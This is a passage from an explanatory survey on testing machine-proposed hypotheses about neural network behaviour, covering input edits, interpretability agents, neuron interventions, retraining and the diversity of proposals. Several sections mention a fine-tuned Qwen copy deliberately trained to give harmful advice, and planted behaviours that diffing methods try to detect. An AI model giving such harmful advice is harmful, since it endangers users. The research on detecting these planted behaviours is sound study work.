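- **The best score without the hypothesis.** For two models, this might be a rule that looks only at the length of an answer or at whether it ends in mid-sentence. For a feature, it might use the position or number of marks. The rule should face exactly the same cases as the judge.
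- **The judge's errors on each side.** Crayton estimates that about 20 true negatives per group are enough to detect a gap of 30 points in false-positive rates, but a gap of 10 points takes nearly 300. Small checks can therefore rule out only gross differences.
- **A repeat with another sample and another judge.** For a subtle change, this may alter the number of accepted hypotheses more than any statistical correction does.
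- **The full count and the size of the effect.** Readers need to know how many hypotheses went through the test, and they need an AUC, or a frequency and an accuracy, with an interval that treats the prompts rather than the answers as the independent units.
- **Separate tests for separate claims.** If a hypothesis combines tone, length and politics, each part should face the judge alone.

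## Testing hypotheses by intervention

Suppose a model sorts product reviews into positive and negative, and a proposer suggests that it makes more errors on informal reviews. On held-out reviews, the error rates are 29% for informal ones and 11% for formal ones, so the hypothesis passes. But informal reviews also tend to be shorter. Say 80% of the informal reviews and 20% of the formal ones are short, and the model gets 35% of short reviews and 5% of long ones wrong, whatever their tone. We would then expect these error rates:

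informal: 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 5% = 29%

formal: 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 5% = 11%

These are the rates we observed, even though tone has no effect at all.

When tone and length are correlated in a set of reviews, testing a network on more held-out reviews from that set won't show which one affects its answer. Comparing only reviews of equal length would rule out length, but reviews that differ in tone may also differ in spelling, sarcasm or the products they discuss. Researchers can instead intervene by editing a review's tone while keeping its length fixed to see whether tone affects the answer. They can also change a unit inside the network to see whether that unit carries the effect, or change the training data and retrain to see where the behavior came from.

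### Editing the input

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in only one property. Karvonen and colleagues used one when they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" and left the rest of the code unchanged. For the reviews, a language model could rewrite each informal review in formal language at the same length, and separately lengthen the original while keeping it informal.

Here are made-up results for 100 short, informal reviews, 40 of which the model originally got wrong. The paraphrase keeps the tone and length the same, so it shows how often rewording alone changes the model's answer.

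| Edit | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Errors after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 5 | 4 | 39 |
| Formal, same length | 7 | 5 | 38 |
| Longer, still informal | 27 | 3 | 16 |

If an edit made no systematic difference, changes in the two directions would be equally likely. A split of 7 to 5 could easily happen by chance, but one at least as uneven as 27 to 3 would happen only about once in 120,000 tries. We can conclude that lengthening short, informal reviews this way prevents about 24 errors per 100, with a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 34.

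Tone could still have a modest effect, because the interval for the formal version runs from about 5 more errors to 9 fewer. The result also doesn't cover long, formal reviews. To test those, we would shorten one copy of each review and make another copy informal.

The sample has to include reviews that the model got right. If we had edited only the 40 errors, even the paraphrase would have seemed to fix 5 of them, and no edit could have made anything worse.

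Minimal pairs are easy to test, since each one takes only a rewrite and another answer from the model. Checking the edits takes most of the effort, because they often change more than one property. A longer review may contain more praise or complaint, and this extra evidence may affect the model's answer rather than the length. Adding sentences with no opinion, such as where the customer bought the product, would help separate the two. A formal rewrite may correct typos or weaken the sentiment. The model may also fail just because the edited text is unnatural.

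### Inserting a failure mode

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) applies this kind of test to explanations of reasoning errors. A language model compares wrong solutions with reference solutions, finds the steps where they diverge, and condenses these into a few failure modes for a group of similar problems. The program then inserts failure modes into problems the model solved and removes them from problems it failed. It recomputes the correct answer whenever an edit changes the numbers.

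Several failure modes can occur together, so Yang divides the effect among them with Shapley values, a method from game theory. A mode's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy when the program adds that mode, across all possible orders of adding the modes. Suppose accuracy is 90% with neither of two modes, 70% with A, 60% with B and 50% with both. Adding A lowers accuracy by 20 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its share of the drop is 15 points. Adding B lowers accuracy by 30 or 20 points, so its share is 25. The two shares add up to the full drop of 40 points.

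Yang selected five modes for each of six groups of problems from mathematics, logic and code. The largest Shapley value was 0.37, for calculating areas in a group of basic math problems. In a group of logic problems, the largest was 0.25, for overlooking constraints. Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of modes, which means 32 combinations for five modes and over a thousand for ten, so the method doesn't scale to long lists.

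When Yang repeated the process on smaller samples, the lists of modes were fairly stable, but their rankings were not. With 40 problems, rank correlations averaged between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These averages come from only three repetitions, but they suggest the values are better for finding likely causes than for deciding which one matters most.

The test is still clearly better than asking a judge why an answer is wrong, because the proposed cause has to change the result. But some of the labels go beyond what the edits can test. "Overlooking constraints" is something the model does, so an editor can't insert it into a problem and can only add a constraint that the model might overlook. Similarly, adding an area calculation makes a problem longer and creates another opportunity for error. Adding a different calculation of about the same length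 would be a useful control, because it would help show whether area calculations cause more errors than extra work in general.

### Agents that choose their own test inputs

An agent can design experiments before it has a firm hypothesis, as Google DeepMind's diffing agents do when they write their own prompts. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this ability, built from more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. The agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs and writes a description of the function. Some functions do arithmetic or rearrange letters, while others imitate a neuron that responds to a concept or look up a fact, such as the capital of a country.

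In one successful run, GPT-4 tried "cat", "tree", "car" and a few other words, and only "car" produced a high value. It then found that "bus" and "motorcycle" also scored high while "airplane" and "boat" did not, and correctly concluded that the function responds to road vehicles.

GPT-4 was the best of the agents, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often missed exceptions, such as a function that behaves differently on a small part of its range. It also did much better when it started from examples. These are GPT-4's success rates at describing concepts and factual relations, where guessing would give about one third:

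| | Concepts | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples only | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Agent chooses all inputs | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Fixed examples, then agent's own tests | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Agents tended to test simple words like "apple" and "dog" first, which doesn't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. The agent's own tests added nothing for concepts once it had good examples, but they helped considerably for relations. Experiments seem most useful after an agent has found roughly the right area to search.

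*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to networks that process images. Its agent, MAIA, was based on GPT-4V and could search a dataset, generate images and edit them, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse. For 85 artificial neurons with known behavior, people preferred MAIA's description to one from an older method that ran no experiments 73% of the time. For the neurons that human experts also described, people preferred MAIA's description to the experts' 53% of the time.

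MAIA's image edits sometimes failed. If a bow tie is still in the picture after an edit meant to remove it, an unchanged activation is not evidence about whether the neuron responds to bow ties. Instructions to replace the bow tie with a plain shirt worked better than instructions to remove it. MAIA also tended to seek confirmation of its hypotheses and to draw conclusions from small samples. To limit this, it could ask a separate copy of GPT-4V with no record of the earlier experiments to describe the images.

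*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called SAIA, which adds a test at the end of each round. The agent generates some images that should score high if its conclusion is right and others that should score low. If the two groups' scores are too similar, it revises its conclusion and tries again, for up to ten rounds. In one case, it first concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings, but the highest scores came from pictures of children playing with the bears, so it revised that conclusion.

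The researchers tested SAIA on 130 image recognition systems with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that works best on beaches. SAIA's conclusions predicted the systems' scores better with each round, but this measure is very similar to SAIA's own test for when to stop. Comparing SAIA's descriptions with the planted ones is a more independent check. When the dependency was strong, a judge found SAIA's description closer to the truth than a competing one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

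Some systems depended on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five systems that required both, such as a detector that preferred wooden benches on beaches, but in only one of the five where either was enough. The researchers suggest that SAIA stops too early, after finding one attribute. A single edit can also miss a cause when another sufficient cause is present. If either wood or a beach is enough, changing a wooden bench on a beach to a metal one has no effect, so the negative result doesn't rule out wood as a cause.

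SAIA also did worse when the planted dependency contradicted a stereotype, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly when the wearer was a man. The paper attributes this partly to the language model's expectations, which may limit the hypotheses it considers. Although experiments can correct a wrong hypothesis, the agent can only test hypotheses it has proposed.

### Changing a unit inside the network

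If a hypothesis about a neuron or feature is meant to explain the model's behavior, changing that unit should change the behavior. Researchers can set the unit to zero, increase it, or replace its value with the one it has on another input. These tests require access to the model's internals, but each takes only a few extra runs.

The explanations that GPT-4 wrote for the neurons of GPT-2 XL were among the first to be tested this way. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues first ran a test without intervention on 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each explanation, then checked whether these activated the neuron. They also searched a large collection of text for phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether these fit the explanation.

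The neurons were active on only 64% of the phrases that fit their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The simulation score can miss such errors because it used only ten excerpts, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "2000 and 2001". If 1% of texts mention 2001, at least one of the five random excerpts will mention it about 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, the incorrect explanation could still get a perfect score.

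For the intervention test, the researchers used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which the model correctly completes with 2024. They replaced a neuron's value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, on both single neurons and groups of neurons. On most tasks, the neurons with the most relevant GPT-4 explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons. Those related to numbers had somewhat more effect than random ones. But neurons whose activations correlated well with the concept had far more effect on every task.

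This is strong evidence against using these explanations to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that they are wrong about what activates the neurons. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so even a perfect explanation of one neuron would not have led to a successful edit. The correlation method shows that the information was present but spread over hundreds of neurons.

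If changing a unit doesn't affect the model's behavior, the unit may play no role, other units may make up for the change, or the task may not use the unit. If the behavior does change, the intervention was enough to affect it, but it may be unlike anything that happens in normal use. For example, if researchers increase a feature far beyond its usual range, the model may produce nonsense.

Editing a sparse autoencoder's feature creates another problem, because researchers have to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares the edited run with one that uses the reconstruction but makes no edit. Any difference between the two runs must come from editing the feature.

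### What a feature responds to and what it does

Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Descriptions based on such inputs don't capture this kind of effect well. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model describe features by the words they make more likely. One method amplifies the feature and records which words' likelihoods rise the most. Another takes less compute and reads the favored words directly from the model's weights.

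In one test of feature descriptions, researchers increased the described feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. They adjusted the strength so that the features changed the model's next-word predictions by similar amounts. A judge then picked the set of texts that best matched the description. For one group of autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating texts and about 55% to 57% with those based on outputs, compared with 33% for guessing. Combining the two kinds of description gave the best results. The researchers call this test fairly noisy, so it is better for comparing methods over many features than for deciding whether a single description is right.

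A feature's input and output descriptions are often both correct but different. One feature was active on texts about business competition and made words about war more likely, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared 100 features for which both descriptions had passed their tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of them. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

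Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, reached a similar result with an agent called DAFI. It writes one hypothesis about what activates a feature, another about what the feature does to the model's output, and a third about how the two are connected. For example, a feature might respond to cats and promote words like "cute" and "lovely". DAFI tests the first hypothesis by having a language model write prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that should not. It tests the second by increasing the feature's activation and checking which words become more or less likely. Among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, 70.7% had different meanings on the two sides. A single label, such as those in most public collections, would leave out part of what these features do.

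DAFI scored 66.7% on its output test, compared with 27.8% for the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues that records which words gain the most. Some of this difference may be due to selection, because DAFI revises its descriptions using the same score. The third hypothesis has weaker support than the other two because a language model rates whether the connection makes sense given the evidence, and a connection can make sense even if the network doesn't work that way.

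Finding a feature that responds to a concept is also easier than finding one that produces it. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had agents search 131,072 features of Gemma 2 9B for the best match to a concept, such as Portuguese text. The agents wrote their own test texts, including near misses such as English texts about Portuguese. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing features that distinguish the concept from similar ones, close to the experts' 98.9. But when the researchers amplified the chosen features to make the model write about the concept or in the language, the best agent's features scored 31.5 and the experts' scored 57.8.

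The second score counts only the improvement over both the unchanged model and a push of the same size in a random direction. This control matters because almost any large push will change what a model writes. The comparison with experts is less fair, since some of their features came from public lists of features known to steer the model well. Still, the agents' low scores show that a feature can detect a concept very well but do little to produce it.

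Many agents still mainly test what a feature responds to. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) compares competing hypotheses on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. It can also run an intervention, but by default the result doesn't affect which hypothesis it selects. Relying on activations is reasonable for a label like "Arabic text", but not for a claim about why the model gave a particular answer. Šekrst and Geld point out that an intervention could also decide between rival explanations from a natural language autoencoder, if the explanations predict different behavior.

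### Retraining

Suppose a model makes more errors on short reviews, and its training data contained few of them. To find out why it makes these errors, researchers have to change its training. They could replace 5,000 long reviews with short ones, keep the mix of tones the same, and retrain. They could also train a second model with 5,000 more informal reviews, keeping the mix of lengths the same. If only the first change reduces the errors, the shortage of short reviews is the more likely cause.

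Testing a hypothesis by changing the training data usually takes more compute than other tests. Fine-tuning a small model takes so little that Goel and colleagues could make thousands of copies, but repeating the full training of a large model for each hypothesis is rarely practical. Outsiders often don't have the training data. Results also vary between training runs, so each version needs several runs. A comparison model should be trained on data with the same number of randomly chosen examples replaced.

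A positive result shows that changing the data changes the behavior under this kind of training, but it doesn't prove that the original data caused the problem in the way the hypothesis describes. Extra short reviews might teach a model to compensate for a weakness that came from somewhere else, such as how it splits text into tokens. A negative result is also inconclusive, because other examples may teach the same habit, or the model may have learned it in an earlier stage of training.

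Retraining only the last layer takes much less computation. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried this with a network that identified four breeds of dog. Each breed usually appeared against a particular background in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. MAIA examined 50 neurons and selected 22 that it labeled as responding to a breed regardless of the background. The researchers then retrained the last layer using only these neurons and the same kind of unbalanced data as before. Accuracy on the test pictures rose from 73.1% to 83.7%. It was 70.5% with 22 random neurons and 75.7% with 22 chosen by a standard statistical method, so using fewer neurons doesn't explain the improvement.

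This supports MAIA's choice of neurons as a group, but not its description of each one. When the researchers used the statistical method on pictures without the link between breed and background, again with 22 neurons, accuracy was 86.5% instead of 75.7%, so the link probably caused much of the loss in accuracy. Because only the last layer changed, the result doesn't show how much the link had affected the features the earlier layers learned.

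## Whether machine proposals widen or narrow the search

Suppose a team studying a new model would find 12 true hypotheses about it without help. With a language model proposing candidates, the team finds 15, but only 8 of these are among the original 12. The team gains seven hypotheses but misses four, perhaps because it spent time checking the machine's list. To measure both effects, we would need to have comparable teams study the same model with and without machine proposals, then count each team's true hypotheses after removing paraphrases.

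Most published experiments examine only the machine's list of hypotheses. Much of the evidence on how varied such lists are comes from other tasks, such as proposing research projects or writing metaphors, and applies to hypotheses about neural networks only by analogy.

### Counting distinct hypotheses

A long list can contain few ideas. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, measure three properties of a list of N proposals:

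validity = (proposals consistent with the data) / N

uniqueness = (distinct proposals) / N

recovery = (distinct valid proposals) / (all valid hypotheses)

Suppose a proposer writes 40 hypotheses about a model and 36 of them are true, but merging the paraphrases leaves only nine true hypotheses and one false one. Validity is 90% (36 of 40) and uniqueness is 25% (10 of 40). If there are 30 true hypotheses to find, recovery is 30% (9 of 30). Recovery is closest to what researchers want to know, but calculating it requires a complete list of the valid hypotheses, which usually exists only for artificial tasks. It also counts hypotheses that everyone had already thought of as much as new ones.

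Without a complete list, we can still measure how evenly the proposals are spread over different ideas. If pᵢ is the share of proposals that express idea i, the effective number of ideas is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If 70 of 100 hypotheses are about length and 10 each are about tone, formatting and warnings, the effective number of ideas is about 2.6, even though the list contains four.

Both approaches need a rule for deciding when two proposals express the same idea. A common rule compares their embeddings and counts the proposals as duplicates if the similarity is above 0.8, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested this threshold on pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. Answers to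 the same prompt share a subject and a format, so their embeddings can be similar even when the ideas differ.

The measured gap in diversity between human and machine text also depends on the embedding. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. On one measure of diversity, the human essays scored 89.0 and the models' essays 83.8 with an embedding of meaning. With an embedding of style, the scores were 3.3 and 1.57, a much larger relative gap.

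We can compare predicates more directly by having a judge apply two of them to the same texts and checking whether its verdicts differ. The verdicts for "uses tables" and "uses the | character" would match on nearly every chatbot answer, so the two predicates count as one finding there, but the verdicts would differ on computer code.

### The case for a wider search

A program can examine far more combinations than a person would think to ask about. The autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used has 61,521 labeled features, which form about 1.9 billion pairs. They looked for pairs that often occur in the same texts but whose labels have little to do with each other, which excludes obvious pairs like "dog" and "pet". In a large text collection called the Pile, the method linked biographies to lists of categories, because many of the biographies came from Wikipedia.

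They also used the features to search the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model, for accidental patterns. They found that math prompts in a particular format make the model write "I hope it is correct" in its answer. Probably no one would have put this on a list of behaviors to test.

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. They made this argument partly in response to two large evaluations with disappointing results. In one, researchers trained classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognizing the names of basketball players, and those that used autoencoder features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. In the other, asking a model to include a concept in its answer worked better than amplifying the matching feature.

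In both evaluations, the researchers had chosen the concept in advance. Peng and colleagues point out that an autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so it is at a disadvantage when detecting a given concept. But a direct classifier can't list concepts that nobody has named. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and further interventions supported this.

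Their best argument is that an unreliable feature can still suggest a good hypothesis, even if it makes a bad detector. Once researchers have put the hypothesis into words, they can test it directly on the texts without relying on the feature. This protects them from false leads, but they can still miss a concept that has no feature or whose feature has a misleading label.

Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer to the question. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. Under this definition, an autoencoder can widen the search without producing new ideas, by picking the relevant concept from a very long list.

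To test the claim fairly, researchers have to compare methods with and without an autoencoder on the same discovery task. On collections of text, the results support the claim. HypotheSAEs produced about twice as many significant hypotheses as its competitors, and Movva and colleagues report that some were absent from earlier detailed analyses of the same headlines and speeches. For comparing two models, which is closer to the question here, Kempf and colleagues found that autoencoders had no clear advantage over a language model that reads the models' answers. The evidence supports using autoencoders for discovery, but it doesn't show that they are generally the best tool.

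An autoencoder's list of features can also have gaps. The autoencoder Jiang and colleagues used has room for 65,536 features, but about 4,000 of them have no label. They suggest this may be because the company that built it removed many of the features related to harm. Someone using it to look for harmful behavior might then lack the features they need.

### Why proposers return to the same ideas

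Si and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8. On average, only about 200 ideas per topic were not duplicates, and that total leveled off as the list grew. Schaeffer's results suggest that this rule may have merged some different ideas, although the two groups used different embeddings. The risk of wrongly merging ideas also grows with the list, because each new idea is compared with more earlier ones. The true number of distinct ideas per topic could be well above 200, but it's very unlikely to be near 4,000.

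Chen, Lin and colleagues explain why drawing more samples may help so little. If a proposer gives hypothesis h a probability of p(h) on each draw, the expected number of different hypotheses after N independent draws is

Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))ᴺ]

Suppose there are 100 valid hypotheses, and a proposer gives 95% of its probability to five of them and divides the rest evenly among the other 95. It will produce about 10 different hypotheses in 100 draws and about 19 in 300. A proposer that chose evenly among all 100 would produce about 63 in 100 draws. A test of validity alone would give both proposers a perfect score, because every proposal is valid.

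One test used puzzles that have many correct answers, such as finding the causal networks that fit a set of experiments. On problems with 160 valid networks, every proposal by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 was valid, but the models recovered only 58% to 72% of the networks in 160 attempts. On problems with 125 valid arrangements of blocks, they recovered 65% to 79%.

Chen, Lin and colleagues call this a collapse, which may be too strong. Choosing evenly and independently would recover only about 63% in both cases, so most of these results show no more repetition than chance would produce. But the input for each proposal included the model's earlier ones, which should have made repetition less likely.

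The hardest puzzles, about how genes interact, gave clearer evidence of narrowing. Recovery ranged from 11% to 48% across seven models, partly because many proposals were invalid. Tripling the number of attempts changed recovery by +1.8, −1.4 and −9.9 percentage points in the three models tested. In a related analysis, none of the seven models found any valid hypothesis that required more than three logical operations. If this bias toward simple answers also affects hypotheses about networks, language models may miss behavior that appears only when several conditions hold together.

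Using several models helps only if they tend to give different answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between the answers of different models. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos. The researchers warn that combining models may therefore add less variety than it seems.

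Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much of this similarity reflects shared ideas, since different ideas can also score above 0.8. They note that the original study had no human answers for comparison. But some of the effect remains, since the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas.

Their results for a single prompt are more informative than the similarity scores. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The rest made many other comparisons, including to a pickpocket and a glacier. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, but much of this variety came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Even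 so, a person who asked for one metaphor about time would probably get the river, whichever of these models they used.

Two isolated cases involving neural networks are also consistent with proposers finding what they already expect and missing faults they share. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, older Claude models guessed published causes from a description alone, so they must have had expectations similar to the researchers'. VibeCheck's GPT-4o proposer overlooked GPT-3.5's tendency to make up facts.

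### What selection leaves out

A later step may discard an unusual hypothesis that the proposer produced. Stating a goal filters hypotheses deliberately, but it will also exclude true differences that the user would have wanted to know about. Scoring can filter them less obviously. For example, ranking hypotheses by how much more often a behavior appears in one model pushes rare differences, such as the Qwen copy's harmful advice, far down the list.

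The judge's instructions can also favor hypotheses that bundle several claims. Kempf and colleagues tell the judge to break each hypothesis into separate criteria and prefer the answer that satisfies more of them. A hypothesis that combines three common habits with one false claim can therefore pass with the false claim included, and the three habits then look like a single finding.

Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate how interesting each hypothesis would be if it were true. The hypothesis that the Qwen copy gives "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice averaged 2.67 out of 5. The raters may have marked it down for being general, since they were told to favor specific conditions and surprising claims. A researcher who read only hypotheses rated 3 or higher would have missed the behavior the model had been trained to have.

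A validator needs a sentence it can apply to a text, so a pattern that is hard to put into words may never be tested. One example is the feature that makes a model write about reputation but responds to no simple kind of input. A program could still measure such a pattern and use it to predict behavior, but a list of sentences would omit it or describe it wrongly.

Reading the list may also anchor researchers, making them stay too close to the first answer they see. Psychologists have studied anchoring mostly with numerical estimates. If a machine's first suggestion is that a model fails on long questions, a researcher may examine different kinds of long question and never check whether the real problem is negation. This seems plausible, but the experiments on machine-generated hypotheses described so far don't measure it. Researchers could measure it by giving two groups the same data, showing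 only one group a machine's list, and counting the true hypotheses that each group finds beyond that list.

### People and machines given the same material

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, made one of the largest comparisons of human and machine ideas. They started with 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each one, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to its main idea, then gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those papers and asked each model to propose a new idea. GPT-5.4 mini sorted all the ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

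Connecting separate lines of research motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. Measured by effective number, the human motivations were about as varied as if they were spread evenly across six kinds, and the models' were about as varied as if they were spread across three to four.

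The difference is large, but two features of the design probably exaggerate it. First, the human ideas came from thousands of research teams, while each set of machine ideas came from one model. A single scientist asked for 11,683 ideas might also become repetitive. Second, the models, unlike the human authors, were instructed to look for gaps across several papers, which encourages ideas that connect those papers.

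The models' ideas weren't necessarily poor. Automatic ratings of how precisely an idea identified a problem averaged 2.60 out of 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas and 2.56 for people's. A reviewer who saw one idea at a time might not notice that the whole set is narrow.

Smaller studies found similar gaps. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares model answers with equally large samples of human answers on tasks such as storytelling and generating ideas. On average, the models' answers covered less of the human range and clustered near its center. In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025), students and language models wrote short descriptions of what a piece of software should do. The models covered the basic requirements well, but the students' descriptions were much more varied.

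A narrow set of ideas can still contain some that look new to people. Si and colleagues asked 79 researchers to review ideas from experts and from a language model without knowing which source each came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' averaged 4.84. The experts said their submissions were, on average, only around the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the study didn't compare the model's ideas with their best work.

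The advantage disappeared once researchers tested the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from people and from a language model, and others reviewed the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the machine's ideas and by 0.63 for the human ones. The machine's ideas were first rated higher on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83, but after testing they scored 4.13 to the human ideas' 4.78, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

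All five studies are analogies. Testing a hypothesis about a network usually takes much less work than carrying out a research project, so more bad proposals can be tolerated. The studies' lesson about novelty ratings still applies. Ratings from people who haven't seen a test are poor evidence that the search has widened, because a false hypothesis can easily look original.

### Estimating what every method missed

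Researchers can check the hypotheses on a list, but they can't easily count the ones missing from it. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't show whether true differences went undetected. They knew that one assumption, that users are women, had been missed only because a team that included some of them had planted it. Tests that measure how many known patterns a method recovers have the opposite problem, because they don't count true patterns that weren't already known.

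Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. They catch and mark some animals, release them, catch another group later and count how many have marks. We can treat two methods for finding differences between models as the two catches. The following numbers are only an illustration.

Method A finds 20 true differences and method B finds 15, with 5 in common. B has found a quarter of the differences that A found. If the methods are independent, B should also have found about a quarter of all the differences, which gives a total of

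20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The methods have found 30 different ones between them, so about 30 remain. This estimate is very rough because there are only five matches. An approximate 95% interval for the total runs from the 30 already found to a little over 80.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because the estimate is too low when both methods tend to find the same obvious differences. Suppose there are 130 differences, of which 10 are obvious and 120 are subtle. A finds 8 of the obvious ones and 12 of the subtle ones, while B finds 5 and 10. We would expect them to share four obvious differences and one subtle one. The counts are again 20, 15 and 5, so the formula still gives 60, less than half the true total.

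The estimate can also be too high. If one method is good at finding formatting habits and the other at finding broad changes in tone, their findings will overlap little even if together they have found nearly everything. False hypotheses also raise the estimate, because two methods are less likely to share them than true ones. If 5 of A's findings and 3 of B's are false and none of these match, the correct estimate is 15 × 12 / 5 = 36.

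The estimate also depends on what counts as the same finding. A stricter rule that accepts only three matches raises it from 60 to 100, and a looser one that accepts ten lowers it to 30. Neither method can find a difference that never appears in the answers to the chosen prompts, so the estimate leaves out such differences.

Despite these problems, the calculation is useful as a warning. If two different methods each report many true hypotheses but few of the same ones, both have probably missed many others. Extensive overlap is weaker evidence that little has been missed, especially if both methods rely on similar language models.

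### Ways to widen the search

A study by Chen, Zhao and Cohan suggests a limit to how much adding more models can widen the search. For each of the nine models in the study, connecting separate work was the stated motivation for at least 47% of its research ideas. Pooling the ideas from all nine would therefore leave that share at 47% or more, roughly four times the human figure.

Combining different kinds of methods looks more promising. In the comparison of Qwen with its fine-tuned copy, each method found something the other missed. Only the language-model pipeline reported that the copy makes up facts, while the features revealed that it promotes "aggressive, high-impact, or rapid growth strategies". Starting with features also makes the choice of candidates independent of what a language model readily suggests. But a language model usually still writes the labels, and it may make an unusual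 feature sound ordinary.

Asking a proposer for more varied answers has had mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity of metaphors. But a more diverse set isn't always more useful. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) describes a pilot study in which a program looked for the right concept for each fact in a table. It used hypotheses written by a language model, and each hypothesis retrieved 200 possible concepts. These are the shares of facts for which the right concept was among those retrieved:

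| How the model wrote four hypotheses | One hypothesis, on average | All four together |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated sampling | 63.3% | 73.5% |
| Prompt that asked for diversity | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Prompts that directed it along different dimensions | 60.4% | 68.2% |

Both special prompts reduced the overlap between hypotheses, but they also made each hypothesis worse, and the total fell. The task is quite different from explaining a network's behavior, but the same could happen there if a proposer has to abandon its best guesses to avoid overlap.

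Chen, Lin and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for hypotheses at each level of complexity in turn. Overall recovery improved in four of seven models, and Grok-4 found 17.2% of the complex hypotheses, having found none before. But overall recovery fell by 7.7 percentage points for GPT-5 and 19.2 for DeepSeek-R1, so this prompt works better in addition to the ordinary search than as a replacement for it.

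Removing duplicate hypotheses during the search can save effort, but it doesn't necessarily widen the search. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that removing duplicates increased the number of unique hypotheses, but that the hypotheses became more varied in meaning mainly when the system also changed how it chose its next experiment.

Researchers can guard against anchoring by writing down their own hypotheses before they see the machine's. They could then check which of the machine's true hypotheses were new to them. Several people should do this separately, since one person's ideas may be as repetitive as a model's. There is little direct evidence on how much this helps, but it takes far less work than most of the tests that follow.

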